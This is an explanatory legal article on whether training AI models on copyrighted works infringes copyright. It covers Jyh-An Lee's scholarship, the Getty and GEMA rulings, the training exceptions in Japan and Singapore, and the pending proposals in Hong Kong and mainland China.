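# Jyh-An Lee on AI training data and copyright exceptions in Asia

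## Whether training an AI model infringes copyright

Jyh-An Lee, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), writes on intellectual property and the internet. Some of his recent work concerns whether a company needs permission to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model on other people's books, pictures and music, and what copyright owners can claim if the company never asked. Courts and legislators in many countries are now considering these questions. Generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from enormous collections of such works. Training them involves a good deal of copying, which copyright gives owners the right to control. Japan and Singapore have statutory exceptions that cover much of this copying, while Hong Kong and mainland China have proposals for exceptions.

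Lee once practised law in Taiwan and holds a doctorate from Stanford, according to CUHK Faculty of Law's *Prof. Jyh-An Lee*. From 2011 to 2014 he co-led the Taiwan chapter of Creative Commons, whose standard licences let authors permit reuse of their work in advance. He has been legal lead of the Hong Kong chapter since October 2018. He edited the Oxford volume *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2021) with Reto Hilty and Kung-Chung Liu. Two of his texts deal directly with training data: the abstract of a May 2025 talk at Durham University, and a 2026 article with Yangzi Li of the National University of Singapore.

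### Where training makes copies

The reproduction right is the copyright owner's exclusive right to copy a work, including digitally. The English statute and Hong Kong's Copyright Ordinance, which follows it closely, treat electronic storage as copying and extend the right to transient copies. The right covers a copy even if nobody reads or sells it.

A developer starts by collecting works. A crawler, a program that visits web pages one after another, saves the text and pictures on each page, and some developers have also downloaded whole libraries of books. Lawyers hardly disagree that each saved file is a complete copy of somebody's work. A photograph is still in copyright when it is on an open web page. *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Li and Lee, 2026) reports that, before the lawsuits multiplied, most developers said they infringed nothing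 because they were using publicly available data. Public availability is relevant to lawful access, the condition in some exceptions that the user obtained the work legitimately, but it does not affect whether anyone copied the work.

Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates and junk, shrinking pictures to a standard size and converting text into tokens, which are short fragments of words, each represented by a number. A lookup table can turn a novel's tokens back into the novel, so in law the tokenized version is still a copy. Copies multiply at this stage to include the raw files, the cleaned files, the backups and the batches that machines briefly load into memory during training. European Union law excuses some of these in-memory copies if, among other conditions, they are transient, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own.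 This exception does not cover a dataset that a company stores for years.

In the training proper, the computer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program compares this with the token that actually came next and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token likelier:

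new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here L measures the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has to predict the random noise added to a picture, but the correction works the same way. The text or picture then leaves the memory, while tiny changes to a great many weights remain. The next example changes those weights again.

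Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses something, but not ideas, facts, methods or styles. Defenders of training argue that a model takes only these unprotected elements, such as how sentences tend to run or how light falls on a face. That is plausible for most of what ends up in the weights. The argument is much weaker for the earlier steps, because the developer copied all of the expression to get at the patterns. A developer without licences therefore needs an exception for collecting and storing the works, even if the weights themselves do not infringe.

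Whether a model's output infringes copyright is a more familiar question. The model computes a new text or image from its weights and the user's prompt. That output infringes if it reproduces a substantial part of a particular work and the resemblance comes from that work rather than coincidence. The training data matters here mainly as evidence that the developer had the work.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

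If a model's weights contain the works it was trained on, anyone who hosts or distributes the model copies or distributes those works again, wherever the training took place. If the weights do not contain the works, a company can train in a country with a generous copyright exception and offer the model everywhere else.

The size of Stable Diffusion counts against the idea that a model is a kind of compressed archive. Its weights take up a few gigabytes, and its developers trained it on something like two billion pictures, which leaves a byte or two for each, about enough to store one or two letters of text. But this is an average, and a model could still store a few works nearly whole. If a song lyric occurs on thousands of web pages, training adjusts the weights in the same way thousands of times, and the model may become able to reproduce the lyric, which engineers call memorisation.

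Two courts ruled on the matter within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions. In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which is liability for importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making it in Britain would have involved infringement. *英國新近著作權侵權案例評析* (王, 2026), a Taiwanese review of recent English cases, explains that the High Court accepted that an intangible electronic copy can be an "article" under the British copyright act of 1988. The court still rejected the claim, because an infringing copy must have held a copy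 of a work at some point, and the weights of Stable Diffusion had never stored any of the works.

In the Munich case, GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT had answered simple prompts with the largely verbatim lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was reproduction, even though the lyrics were spread across the weights as probabilities, because a user could make them perceptible again with a short prompt. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining (TDM), the computer analysis of large collections of works to extract patterns and other information, did not apply. The exception allows copying for analysis, and keeping a whole lyric in the model goes beyond that. The court held OpenAI, not the user who typed the prompt, responsible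 for the output.

The two decisions rested on different evidence, so they conflict less than they appear to. The English judge ruled on a model that, on the evidence before her, stored none of the works. The Munich judges saw nearly complete texts that the model had produced on request. The general claim that a trained model is a copy of its training data therefore fails, but the Munich ruling supports the narrower claim that a model can contain copies of particular works, which seems right on the technical facts. It remains unclear how an English court would treat a model that demonstrably reproduces works it was trained on. The answer matters for Hong Kong because its ordinance defines an infringing copy in much the same words as the British act. Both rulings came from courts of first instance. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, and the Munich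 judgment was open to appeal when delivered.

### Exceptions and their limits

A copyright exception is a statutory rule that permits a use that would otherwise need the owner's permission. The three-step test in the Berne Convention and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property limits the exceptions countries can create. Exceptions must be special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

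For AI training, the second condition causes the most trouble. A novelist normally exploits a novel by selling it to readers, and a developer who copies it to count patterns takes no reader away. But Li and Lee point out that Google and OpenAI, which used to rely on freely scraped data, have begun to pay large sums for licences, and that owners lose this income when developers train without permission. If selling training data is now a normal way to exploit a work, an exception for training interferes with it. This argument is partly circular, because developers will pay for permission mostly where they think the law requires it, so the size of the market depends partly on the rule it is supposed to justify. To avoid this problem, scholars have proposed wider compulsory licensing, which lets developers use a work without asking but requires them to pay.

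The United States has no special exception for training and relies on fair use, an open-ended exception that courts apply case by case by weighing the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse its taking of books from pirate sites. The company later settled for $1.5 billion. The Taiwanese blogger knightmare (2026) concludes from these events, in *訓練資料的版權戰*, that "training" is not a single act. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v Meta*, largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

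### What Lee says about the input side

Lawyers often call the use of works in training the input question, to distinguish it from the question of who owns a model's output. For years Lee wrote and spoke almost entirely about output. In December 2019 he told Qu (2019), for the *South China Morning Post* article *Legal experts grapple with copyright when it comes to works created using artificial intelligence*, that giving AI legal ownership of its works would be "quite problematic". He also said that AI had attracted heavy investment without copyright in AI-generated works, so intellectual property was apparently not needed as an incentive. None of his remarks there concerned training. A notice about the interview, CUHK Faculty of Law's *Prof. Jyh-An LEE quoted by the South China Morning Post on AI* (2019), lists how far AI may use third parties' copyrighted data in machine learning as a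 debatable question, but the faculty wrote that sentence and took no position in it.

The abstract of Lee, Hilty and Liu (2021), *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, includes the "copying of data required for much AI to work" among the book's topics. In their introduction, the three editors aim "to elucidate the general challenges and opportunities faced by every jurisdiction", as quoted in Elisabeth Kasznar Fekete's review for The Trademark Reporter (2023). The themes she draws from the book are the boost that AI gives to innovation, its usefulness to counterfeiters, and the lack of specific regulation in some countries. These descriptions present the book as a survey of the field and do not commit Lee to a position on whether training infringes copyright.

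Mezei's (2022) review of *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* attributes the arguments about training to contributors other than Lee. Tianxiang He doubted that copyright law was flexible enough for data mining and training, and proposed a semi-open exception for data analysis, chiefly with China in mind. Benjamin Sobel thought much of the debate was misplaced, since some machine learning relies on unprotected data and some uses fall outside copyright. Kung-Chung Liu and Shufeng Zheng held that the AI industry needs access to data more than protection for it, and favoured a fair dealing clause, which is an exception for fair uses with a stated purpose. Lee's own chapter covered computer-generated works under the British act, which concerns output rather than training. Of his earlier publications listed in ADNDRC's *Jyh-An Lee*, the closest to the training question is a 2019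 note on a Taiwanese case that treated making a database out of other people's compilations as fair use.

By 2025 Lee had turned to training data itself. In his abstract for Durham University's *International Conference on IP and AI in the Age of Technology Race* (2025), he called copyright infringement the predominant claim in lawsuits over training data, listed other claims ranging from unjust enrichment to privacy, and described the copyright debates as a foundation for reforms "that extend beyond copyright law". In their 2026 article, Li and Lee go further beyond copyright, arguing that owners should have another claim to fall back on. They observe that there is "no international consensus on the optimal approach to copyright law" for AI, and that courts may hesitate to call training wrongful for fear of holding the technology back. They also note that the judge in *Andersen v Stability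 AI*, a case that artists brought over image generators, dismissed some of the direct infringement claims because the plaintiffs had not made the law and the facts clear enough. Lee is not known to have published a yes-or-no answer on whether training infringes the reproduction right.

### The Ghibli-style image

On 26 March 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that let people turn their own photographs into cartoons in the style of well-known animators. The most popular style was that of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese studio behind *Spirited Away*. The Star's *ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns* (2025) reported fans' delight and concerns about how such tools will affect artists' livelihoods. The studio once spent 15 months animating a single four-second scene, according to a Conventus Law analysis under Hong Kong law, while the imitations spread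 online within days. Lee discussed the images with the Hong Kong newspaper *Ming Pao* that April, according to CUHK Faculty of Law's *Prof. Jyh-An LEE was interviewed by Ming Pao regarding copyright issues* (2025).

Suppose someone uploads a wedding photograph and gets back a Ghibli-style version with soft colours, round faces and a painted summer sky. The couple, the pose and the composition come from the photograph, and only the style comes from Ghibli. Lawyers across the region agree that copyright does not protect a style, because it counts as an idea. Conventus Law explains that copyright covers the original expression of an idea and never the idea itself. In Japan, a ministry official told a parliamentary committee that copyright does not protect styles and ideas, and distinguished them from images that strongly resemble existing ones, as The Express Tribune's *Japan debates legality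 of AI-generated Studio Ghibli art* (2025) reported. Legal experts in Singapore told Chia (2025), in *Will users, organisations be in trouble for posting Ghibli-style AI pictures?*, that current laws offered little recourse despite public outcry about plagiarism. The artists who sued in *Andersen* also argued that using their "artistic identities", including their styles, violated their right of publicity, but the court dismissed that claim too, with leave to amend it.

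A user might ask for a large grey forest spirit waiting at a bus stop in the rain, beside a girl with an umbrella, and the model might return something close to the famous scene in *My Neighbor Totoro*. The drawing of the character and the composition of the shot are expression, not style, so the studio can compare the two pictures and point to the similarities. It could object to them even if OpenAI had licensed every frame for training, unless the licence covered such output.

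Neither picture shows whether OpenAI copied Ghibli's films or stills to train the model. Fans have posted drawings in Ghibli's style for decades, and the model could have learned much of the look from them. If OpenAI did copy the films, it did so before any user typed a prompt. The legality of those copies depends on the copyright exceptions of the country where OpenAI made them, and a harmless output such as the wedding picture would not excuse them.

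The losses that worry illustrators come mostly from imitation of their style, which copyright does not protect. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models*, 2026), Guido Westkamp of Queen Mary University of London objects that the focus on training forces lawyers to ask how long copies last, which does little to show whether the output replaces the work in the market or injures the author's personal interests. This is hard to answer as a criticism of policy, but litigants have to rely on the law as it stands. An illustrator who loses commissions to imitations that don't resemble any particular drawing can sue only over the copies made in training.

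## The exceptions in Japan and Singapore

An illustrator's claim over training copies fails if a copyright exception covers them. Japan and Singapore have some of the most liberal rules on AI training in the world, as Hays (2024) notes in *AI Training and Copyright Infringement*, and both let companies train for profit. Japan's exception depends mainly on why somebody copied the work, while Singapore's depends more on how they got hold of it and who else receives the copy.

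### Japan's Article 30-4

Japan adopted the world's first TDM exception in 2009 and rewrote it in 2018 as Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act. The article lets anyone exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary", as long as the purpose is not for the user or anyone else to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work". Lawyers call this a non-enjoyment purpose. Reading a novel or watching a film counts as enjoyment, but calculating which words tend to follow others does not. The article's examples include data analysis, meaning statistical work such as extracting or comparing the language, sounds or images in many works. A proviso excludes uses that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the kind of work and how the user exploits it.

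The words "in any way" cover more than copying. A developer may also annotate works or pass them to other companies, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The use must be limited to what is necessary, but a statistical analysis of a text generally needs the whole text, so this limit mainly affects copies that contribute nothing to the analysis.

Article 30-4 applies no matter who does the analysis. It does not require lawful access, and owners cannot opt out, that is, reserve their rights so that the exception no longer covers their work. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, points out in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024) that these features make the exception more robust than those of other countries. He has called Japan a paradise for machine learning and has urged the country since 2016 to exploit the exception.

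Ueno also sat on the subcommittee that interpreted Article 30-4 for the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright. The subcommittee met seven times from July 2023, received 24,938 public comments and published its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" in March 2024. The guidance does not bind the courts, although Tsunoda (2025), in *AI and Copyright landscape in Japan and Singapore*, thinks it gives businesses and judges important practical certainty.

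The subcommittee's central point is that a developer can have two purposes at once. Article 30-4 does not apply if the developer copies works both for analysis and so that people can enjoy their original expression. One example in the guidance is training an existing model further on particular works with the intention of reproducing all or part of their expression. Further training on a small amount of data may fall outside the article even without that intention.

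Some Japanese lawyers disagree. Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe, whom Ueno cites, argue that all data analysis must qualify because Article 30-4 lists it as an example of non-enjoyment. This argument is strong on the wording alone. The rebuttal rests on Article 47-5, a separate exception that allows minor output of works alongside the results of a search or an analysis, and preparations for such output. That exception would be largely unnecessary if Article 30-4 already covered copying meant to produce the output.

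A developer's purpose is hard to prove, and the subcommittee was cautious about inferring it from what a model produces. Output that overlaps with a training work does not ordinarily show an enjoyment purpose, so a developer does not lose the protection of Article 30-4 merely because its model occasionally recites a song. If such overlaps happen "remarkably frequently", a court may treat that as one factor indicating an enjoyment purpose. The December 2023 draft did not include the word "remarkably". The subcommittee added it after Ueno objected that companies might otherwise feel obliged to prevent frequent overlaps to keep the exception.

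The proviso clearly applies to copying a database that is sold for AI training, because a company that does so without paying takes what the owner was selling. AXIES, an association of Japanese universities concerned with information technology, includes this case in its list of excluded uses. It is harder to say whether the proviso applies to a model trained only on, for example, Studio Ghibli's films or Akira Toriyama's manga that generates many new pictures in the same style. Some commentators argue that this damages the creator's future sales and should trigger the proviso. The subcommittee kept to the conventional view that copyright does not protect creators from losing business to pictures that share only their style.

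Li and Lee observe that Google and OpenAI now pay large sums for licences, and this could extend the proviso beyond the database example. If using any work that a developer might pay for counted as a lost sale, Article 30-4 would cover very little. Limiting the proviso to products already on sale for analysis avoids that result, but it helps publishers with the means to build such products far more than it helps a single illustrator.

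### The press publishers' lawsuits

In August 2025, major Japanese news publishers sued Perplexity, an American company whose AI search service composes answers from material it finds on the web. According to Tsunoda, this was the first time a major news publisher had sued an AI developer over copyright in Japan. Perplexity appeared to have no Japanese office, so the publishers would probably have to serve the complaint in the United States. In September 2025, Tsunoda expected the Tokyo District Court to take a year or more to issue its first ruling.

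The suits may settle less about training than their prominence suggests. An AI search service writes its summaries for people to read, so it is hard to argue that the purpose is non-enjoyment. The subcommittee thought that such a service might instead rely on Article 47-5, but that article covers only uses that are minor and incidental to the search or analysis. Ueno gives the older example of a plagiarism checker that displays the matching passages next to its result. A summary that people can read instead of the newspaper is much harder to call minor.

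### Singapore's sections 243 and 244

Singapore's exception took effect on 21 November 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under section 243 of the Copyright Act 2021, computational data analysis includes using a program to "identify, extract and analyse information or data" from a work, and using the work "as an example of a type of information or data" to make a program function better with that type. The Act's example of the second activity is using images to train a program to recognise images. Because the definition uses the word "includes", other kinds of analysis may also qualify.

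Edwin Tong, then Second Minister for Law, told Parliament that computational data analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expressive nature. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (January 2026) rejects this as a limit on the section. Authors express themselves through word choice, word order and grammar, and language models learn from these same features, so a developer could hardly analyse a novel without using them. The section's wording contains no such limit, and Singapore's courts do not let a minister's speech override clear words. The Academy's reading is convincing, and it means Singapore has no test like Japan's enjoyment test.

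Section 244 sets conditions on the copying. The developer must make the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare works for it, and must not use the copy for anything else. Commercial use is allowed. The developer must also have lawful access to the work when making the copy, so someone who gets around a paywall does not qualify. A developer who copied a page while it was open still meets this condition if the publisher later puts the page behind a paywall.

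Singapore restricts sharing more than Japan does. The developer may supply the copies to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research or study. A hospital that hires a specialist firm to train a model on its licensed journals may therefore lose the exception by sending the firm the journals. The Singapore Academy of Law sees an argument that the hospital and the firm are collaborating, but finds no clear support for it in the text, and recommends an amendment to allow outsourcing.

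The copy that a developer works from must also not be an infringing copy, with two exceptions. Creative First, a website critical of the law, describes one as an "I didn't know" defence for users who did not know, or could not reasonably have known, that the source was infringing. The other applies where infringing copies are necessary for a prescribed purpose.

Copyright owners cannot contract out of the exception. Section 187 makes a contract term void to the extent that it excludes or restricts computational data analysis, even indirectly, and section 188 voids a choice of foreign law made mainly to evade the exception. A website's terms cannot, for instance, limit analysis to non-commercial projects, but they can still bar users from its non-public areas, because that regulates access. The distinction is awkward online because keeping someone off a page also prevents them from copying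 it.

The Act's illustration treats access in breach of a database's terms of use as unlawful. The Academy doubts that this works, since a breach of contract is only a private wrong and an illustration cannot change what a section means. It recommends writing the rule into section 244, but does not recommend giving legal force to robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator can ask for crawlers to stay away. Parliament would then be enforcing in a text file the same restriction that section 187 makes void in a contract. Singapore therefore has no opt-out like the one Hong Kong has proposed.

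In a second report, published in March 2026, the Singapore Academy of Law (2026) recommended no changes to the law of infringement in response to generative AI. It found no sign of a deficiency and preferred to leave the remaining uncertainties to the courts, because they depend on the facts of each case. No claim about generative AI had yet reached the High Court. The Academy says that copying works to train a generative model appears to be computational data analysis. It expects developers to plead this exception rather than Singapore's fair use exception, because they then need no evidence about the market for the works. Before the Act took effect, David Tan and Thomas Lee (not Jyh-An Lee) had asked in *Copying Right in Copyright Law* (2021) for it to include more illustrations to clear up its grey areas.

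### Three training sets under both laws

Japan and Singapore both permit a developer to crawl and copy millions of public web pages to train a general language model, regardless of any robots.txt file. In Japan, this is data analysis on a large number of works, and nobody is meant to enjoy the pages through the model. In Singapore, the pages serve as examples that improve a program. Some pages will contain pirated text, but a developer in Singapore who does not know this keeps the exception. The practical difference is that a developer in Japan can later hand the dataset to a contractor, while doing so in Singapore conflicts with the words "does not supply" in the exception.

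If the finished model has memorised some of the pages, the developer has another argument under Singapore's Act. Section 244 treats storing a copy as part of making it, so works that remain in the weights might also be permitted copies. The Singapore Academy of Law raises this argument but questions whether it covers storage that the developer never intended. That doubt is reasonable, because the Act permits copies made "for the purpose of" analysis, and most developers regard memorisation as a fault.

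Japanese and Singaporean law differ when a developer tunes an image model on sixty drawings by one illustrator in order to imitate them. In Japan, sixty drawings may not be "a large number of works", in which case the developer would have to rely on the general words of Article 30-4 instead of the data analysis example. If the developer wants the model to reproduce the illustrator's characters or compositions, the copying has an enjoyment purpose as well as an analytical one, and the exception does not apply.

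A developer who wants only the style has a better case, though how much better is disputed. In *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for "Research" and "Learning"* (Rosati, 2025), Eleonora Rosati of Stockholm University reads the Agency's English overview as excluding training on one musician's repertoire for output in that musician's style. The list by AXIES excludes only training aimed at "the creative expressions of that creator", which fits better with the subcommittee's view that copyright does not protect style. In practice, it may be difficult to train on sixty drawings and take only their style.

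Singapore would probably permit the same copying if the developer had lawful access to genuine copies. The drawings are examples that improve a program, and the Academy considers several common fine-tuning methods to fall within section 243. Neither section mentions enjoyment or prejudice to the owner. The illustrator could quote the minister's assurance that analysis leaves expression alone, but the text does not support it. An illustrator in Singapore whose imitators take only the style would then probably have no copyright claim left.

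Singapore is stricter than Japan when a training set comes from a pirate library. A developer who knowingly downloads books from such a site is using what section 244 calls an "infringing copy", so the exception does not apply unless the developer has a prescribed purpose, even if the training that follows is ordinary. Without such a purpose, the developer could rely only on fair use, which did not excuse Anthropic's pirated books in California.

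Article 30-4 contains no equivalent words. Ueno says that it requires neither lawful access nor a lawful copy. Rosati disagrees, citing the Agency's overview to argue that unlawful sources count against the developer in Japan too. Non-binding guidance cannot add a condition to a statute, so her reading needs some support in the text. The proviso is the most likely source, since it directs courts to the circumstances in which the developer exploits the work. An author could argue that obtaining a pirated copy of a book that is on sale is unreasonable prejudice. The argument is respectable, but a court would have to accept it, whereas Singapore's Act already contains the rule.

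### Whether countries are converging

The American law professors Matthew Sag and Peter Yu are optimistic about this patchwork. In *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* (Sag and Yu, 2025), they argue that countries with very different legal traditions are settling on the same position, which allows training without permission in some circumstances. They attribute this to copyright law everywhere separating ideas from expression, countries competing for the AI industry, and legislators tending to choose a middle path over an extreme one. In their view, the laws all allow "nonexpressive" uses, in which a machine processes a work without passing its expression on to anyone.

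The two statutes support the paper's points about the general language model and competition. Tong told Parliament that the exception would help Singapore's AI and technology sectors grow, and Hays reports that copyright industries contributed around 5% of the country's GDP, while the digital economy contributed over 17%. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party called its 2024 policy paper "Towards the most AI-friendly country". The statutes give less clear support for the middle path, as both countries went well beyond the European Union, where copyright owners can opt out of commercial mining.

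The two countries' conditions also differ. Japan is probably stricter about training on a single illustrator's work, and Singapore about training on a pirate library. Both differences matter to the people concerned. Sag and Yu warn that American litigation, licensing deals and the EU's AI Act could upset the equilibrium. Li and Lee's remark that there is no international consensus on the best approach is compatible with the convergence argument, because countries may agree that some unlicensed training should be lawful and still disagree about which owners can object.

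### Whether developers still need licences

Rosati reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Sag and Yu. She examines whether developers can rely on exceptions for research and teaching, mainly in the European Union and Britain, and concludes that no exception or fair use defence anywhere fully covers unlicensed training. IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, requested the study, though the views are her own. She argues that text and data mining is only part of AI training, and that every exception presupposes lawful access and must satisfy the three-step test. In her view, a service that trains on songs to produce competing songs would fail that test, so the only dependable course is to buy licences.

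The first of these arguments does not apply well to Singapore. Section 243 covers not only mining for information but also using works as examples to improve a program, which fairly describes training. Rosati's discussion of Singapore is mostly about fair use, where she expects courts to side with owners, and she addresses the specific exception only in connection with lawful access. She is right that a developer needs lawful access to rely on the exception, but a developer who has it needs no research purpose and no second licence for the analysis. In Japan, too, the Agency's guidance treats ordinary training as data analysis, and the general wording of Article 30-4 would cover other steps with a non-enjoyment purpose.

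Lee's conclusion is stronger than the reasons given for it, because some developers will still have to pay under both laws. A Japanese company needs a licence for a database whose owner sells it for training. In Singapore, a newspaper can keep its archive behind a paywall and charge for access, although a clause that adds a fee for analysis might be void under section 187. Neither exception covers output that reproduces someone's work.

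Both exceptions also have territorial limits. Section 244 covers foreign works, but only if they are copied in Singapore, and the Singapore Academy of Law thinks a developer probably could not use it as a defence in a foreign court. Rosati argues that the EU's AI Act requires developers to comply with European copyright law for any model they offer in the EU, wherever they trained it. Other scholars dispute this. If she is right, a company that lawfully trains a model in Tokyo or Singapore would still have to respect European opt-outs to sell it in Europe.

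## The proposals in Hong Kong and mainland China

Hong Kong's government has proposed an exception much like Singapore's, but it would not apply to works whose copyright owners opt out or offer licences. Courts in mainland China have had to judge AI training under a list of permitted uses that legislators last revised in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Why fair dealing is not enough in Hong Kong

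Hong Kong has no open-ended fair use exception. Its Copyright Ordinance allows fair dealing only for certain purposes, such as research, private study, criticism, news reporting, parody and teaching. A company that trains a model would have to argue that the training is research. It could do so because the Ordinance does not limit research to non-commercial work, but the argument gets weaker as engineers move from experiments to building a product.

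Even if training counts as research, the court must decide whether the dealing was fair. It considers, among other things, whether the dealing is commercial, how much of the work the developer took and how the dealing affects the potential market for the work. The first two factors weigh against a company that copies whole articles to build a chatbot for sale, and the third does too if publishers sell training licences. No Hong Kong court is known to have ruled on this.

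In its 2025 paper for the Legislative Council, *Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance regarding Protection for Artificial Intelligence Technology Development*, the Hong Kong Government considers that developers who digitise, format or store works for machine learning already need a licence or an exception.

### The proposed exception

The Hong Kong government consulted the public from 8 July to 8 September 2024 and presented its plan in February 2025. The plan would let users copy works for "computational data analysis and processing", commercially or not. Its definition of that term closely follows Singapore's. The exception would cover copying but not adaptation, so a developer could not use it to defend output that adapts someone's drawing.

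Developers would need lawful access to the works and could not use infringing copies. Both conditions resemble those in section 244 of Singapore's Act, but the government's list makes no allowance for developers who did not know a copy was infringing. A bill without such an allowance would give developers who crawl the web much less protection than it appears to. Developers would also have to keep and disclose records of where the works came from, a duty modelled on the EU's AI Act.

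The exception would not apply if the owner had expressly reserved its rights. For material on the open web, the government suggests a machine-readable reservation, with details to follow in a non-binding code of practice. In *Copyright owners get to opt out amid AI law fears*, David Wong, the Director of Intellectual Property, says owners can simply declare that they refuse to let others use their works. Crawlers would still have to be able to find that declaration.

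The exception would also not apply where a relevant licensing scheme is available. The government took this condition from existing exceptions in the Ordinance, where a licensing scheme means a set of standing terms for whole classes of use. A one-off deal between a newspaper and an AI company would therefore probably not count, while a music collecting society could take its entire repertoire out of the exception by publishing a tariff. This partly solves the circularity in arguments about lost licence fees, because the exception would shrink as owners set up licensing schemes. But the owners who can do so are mostly large publishers and collecting societies, and an illustrator who belongs to no such body would have to rely on the opt-out.

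Developers would probably be left with works whose owners had not organised or did not object. Those works could still make up most of the web by volume, but they might not include the books, films and newspaper archives that developers most want.

### How the submissions divided

The consultation drew 62 written submissions. Copyright owners or their organisations sent 24, the technology industry 11, intellectual property practitioners and other legal respondents 7, and other bodies and individuals 20. The Commerce and Economic Development Bureau (CEDB) names the Motion Picture Association, Sony Music, the Composers and Authors Society of Hong Kong, the software industry group BSA and the Asia Internet Coalition among the respondents.

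Nearly all the copyright owners opposed the exception, and almost all the technology groups supported it. Most of the other respondents were also in favour, so the Hong Kong Government could report general support. That tally is little evidence of the exception's merits, since it depends on who chose to respond.

The owners mainly argued that a market for training licences already exists and is growing, and that the exception would undercut it. Some added that this, together with competition from the trained model's output, would breach the three-step test. The government answered that the exception has a defined purpose and that its conditions, particularly the licensing carve-out, protect the market. About half of the opponents proposed limits, such as restricting the exception to non-commercial research, in case the government went ahead.

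Technology firms argued that a broad exception would give them legal certainty and spare them the cost of negotiating licences for huge numbers of works, but two of their organisations wanted the exception only for non-commercial scientific research. A few groups opposed attaching any conditions to it, arguing that nobody enjoys the author's expression during analysis. Japan's Article 30-4 rests on essentially the same reasoning.

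Some technology groups objected that the opt-out would leave gaps in datasets and that a small firm could hardly check whether each owner had opted out. Some copyright owners said it put the burden on the wrong party and asked for an opt-in instead. The government replied, correctly, that an exception that depends on the owner's consent is not an exception. An opt-in would leave owners and developers roughly where they are now.

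*Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper from the Asia Video Industry Association (AVIA), raises a more practical objection. A studio can use a robots.txt file to keep crawlers off its own website, but the file doesn't stop them from copying the same film from YouTube or a pirate site. AVIA wants a reservation that stays with the work, through persistent metadata or a matching system like the one YouTube uses to detect uploads. The limited reach of robots.txt is a serious problem for the opt-out, although the ban on infringing copies would help with pirate sites. AVIA is less convincing when it says that other jurisdictions restrict their exceptions to non-commercial use, because those in Japan, Singapore and the European Union also cover commercial use.

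### No bill so far

The government planned to introduce a bill in the first half of 2025 and pass it before the Legislative Council's term ended. In an article that spring, David Wong wrote that the Council's panel supported the plan but that some people, especially in the creative industries, were worried about copyright protection. Officials had met nearly 70 representatives of the news media, publishing, film, broadcasting and music within a few weeks. Wong stressed that the exception would let people use works only under certain conditions.

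No bill appeared in the first half of 2025. HKU's *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception* (2025), a guide for researchers at the University of Hong Kong, notes that the government had still announced no update after the Council's last regular meeting of the year. CEDB's web page *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the February paper and Wong's article but no bill.

No bill appears to have followed by early December 2026. On 2 December, Paul Lam, the Secretary for Justice, told a forum that a working group had finished an initial review of more than 600 existing laws and that the government was considering new or amended legislation on AI (东方财富网, *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例*, 2026). Developers in Hong Kong still have to rely on fair dealing or buy licences.

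The Hong Kong government had pointed to a British proposal for a commercial exception with an opt-out as a model, but British ministers paused that proposal in March 2026. Their consultation had drawn more than 11,500 responses, which overwhelmingly rejected it, according to New Law Journal's *Data mining reprieve* (2026). The European Union still has an opt-out, so Hong Kong can still cite a precedent.

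### Article 24 of China's Copyright Law

Article 24 lists uses that require no permission or payment, such as private study, quotation, news reporting and official use by state bodies. One item lets teachers and researchers copy published works in small quantities for classroom teaching or scientific research. A university laboratory might rely on it for a small experiment, but it does not fit a company that copies millions of works to build a product.

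The 2020 amendment wrote the last two parts of the three-step test, on normal exploitation and harm to the owner, into the article. It also added a thirteenth item for "other circumstances" that laws or administrative regulations provide for. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that a use must both fit an item on the list and pass the test. The new item therefore does not allow a judge to create an exception for training. The national legislature or the State Council, China's central government, would have to provide for one.

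Legislators did not add a TDM exception in 2020, although Japan and the European Union had recently adopted theirs and some Chinese scholars had asked for one, at least for research. The revision was mainly about other matters, such as new rights and stronger remedies, and there was no agreement on how open the list of exceptions should be. Courts had reached opposite results in similar cases, which made a flexible standard look risky. Legislators left new technologies to the thirteenth item on the list and to the regulations that implement the law. The National Copyright Administration was still revising those regulations in 2025, despite resistance from copyright owners.

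The rules that Chinese ministries issued for generative AI in July 2023 require providers to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property, but they do not settle whether training infringes. An earlier draft would have banned training data containing content that infringes intellectual property. The final version instead regulates what the provider does with the data. This leaves room for an exception, but ministerial rules rank too low to create one under Article 24.

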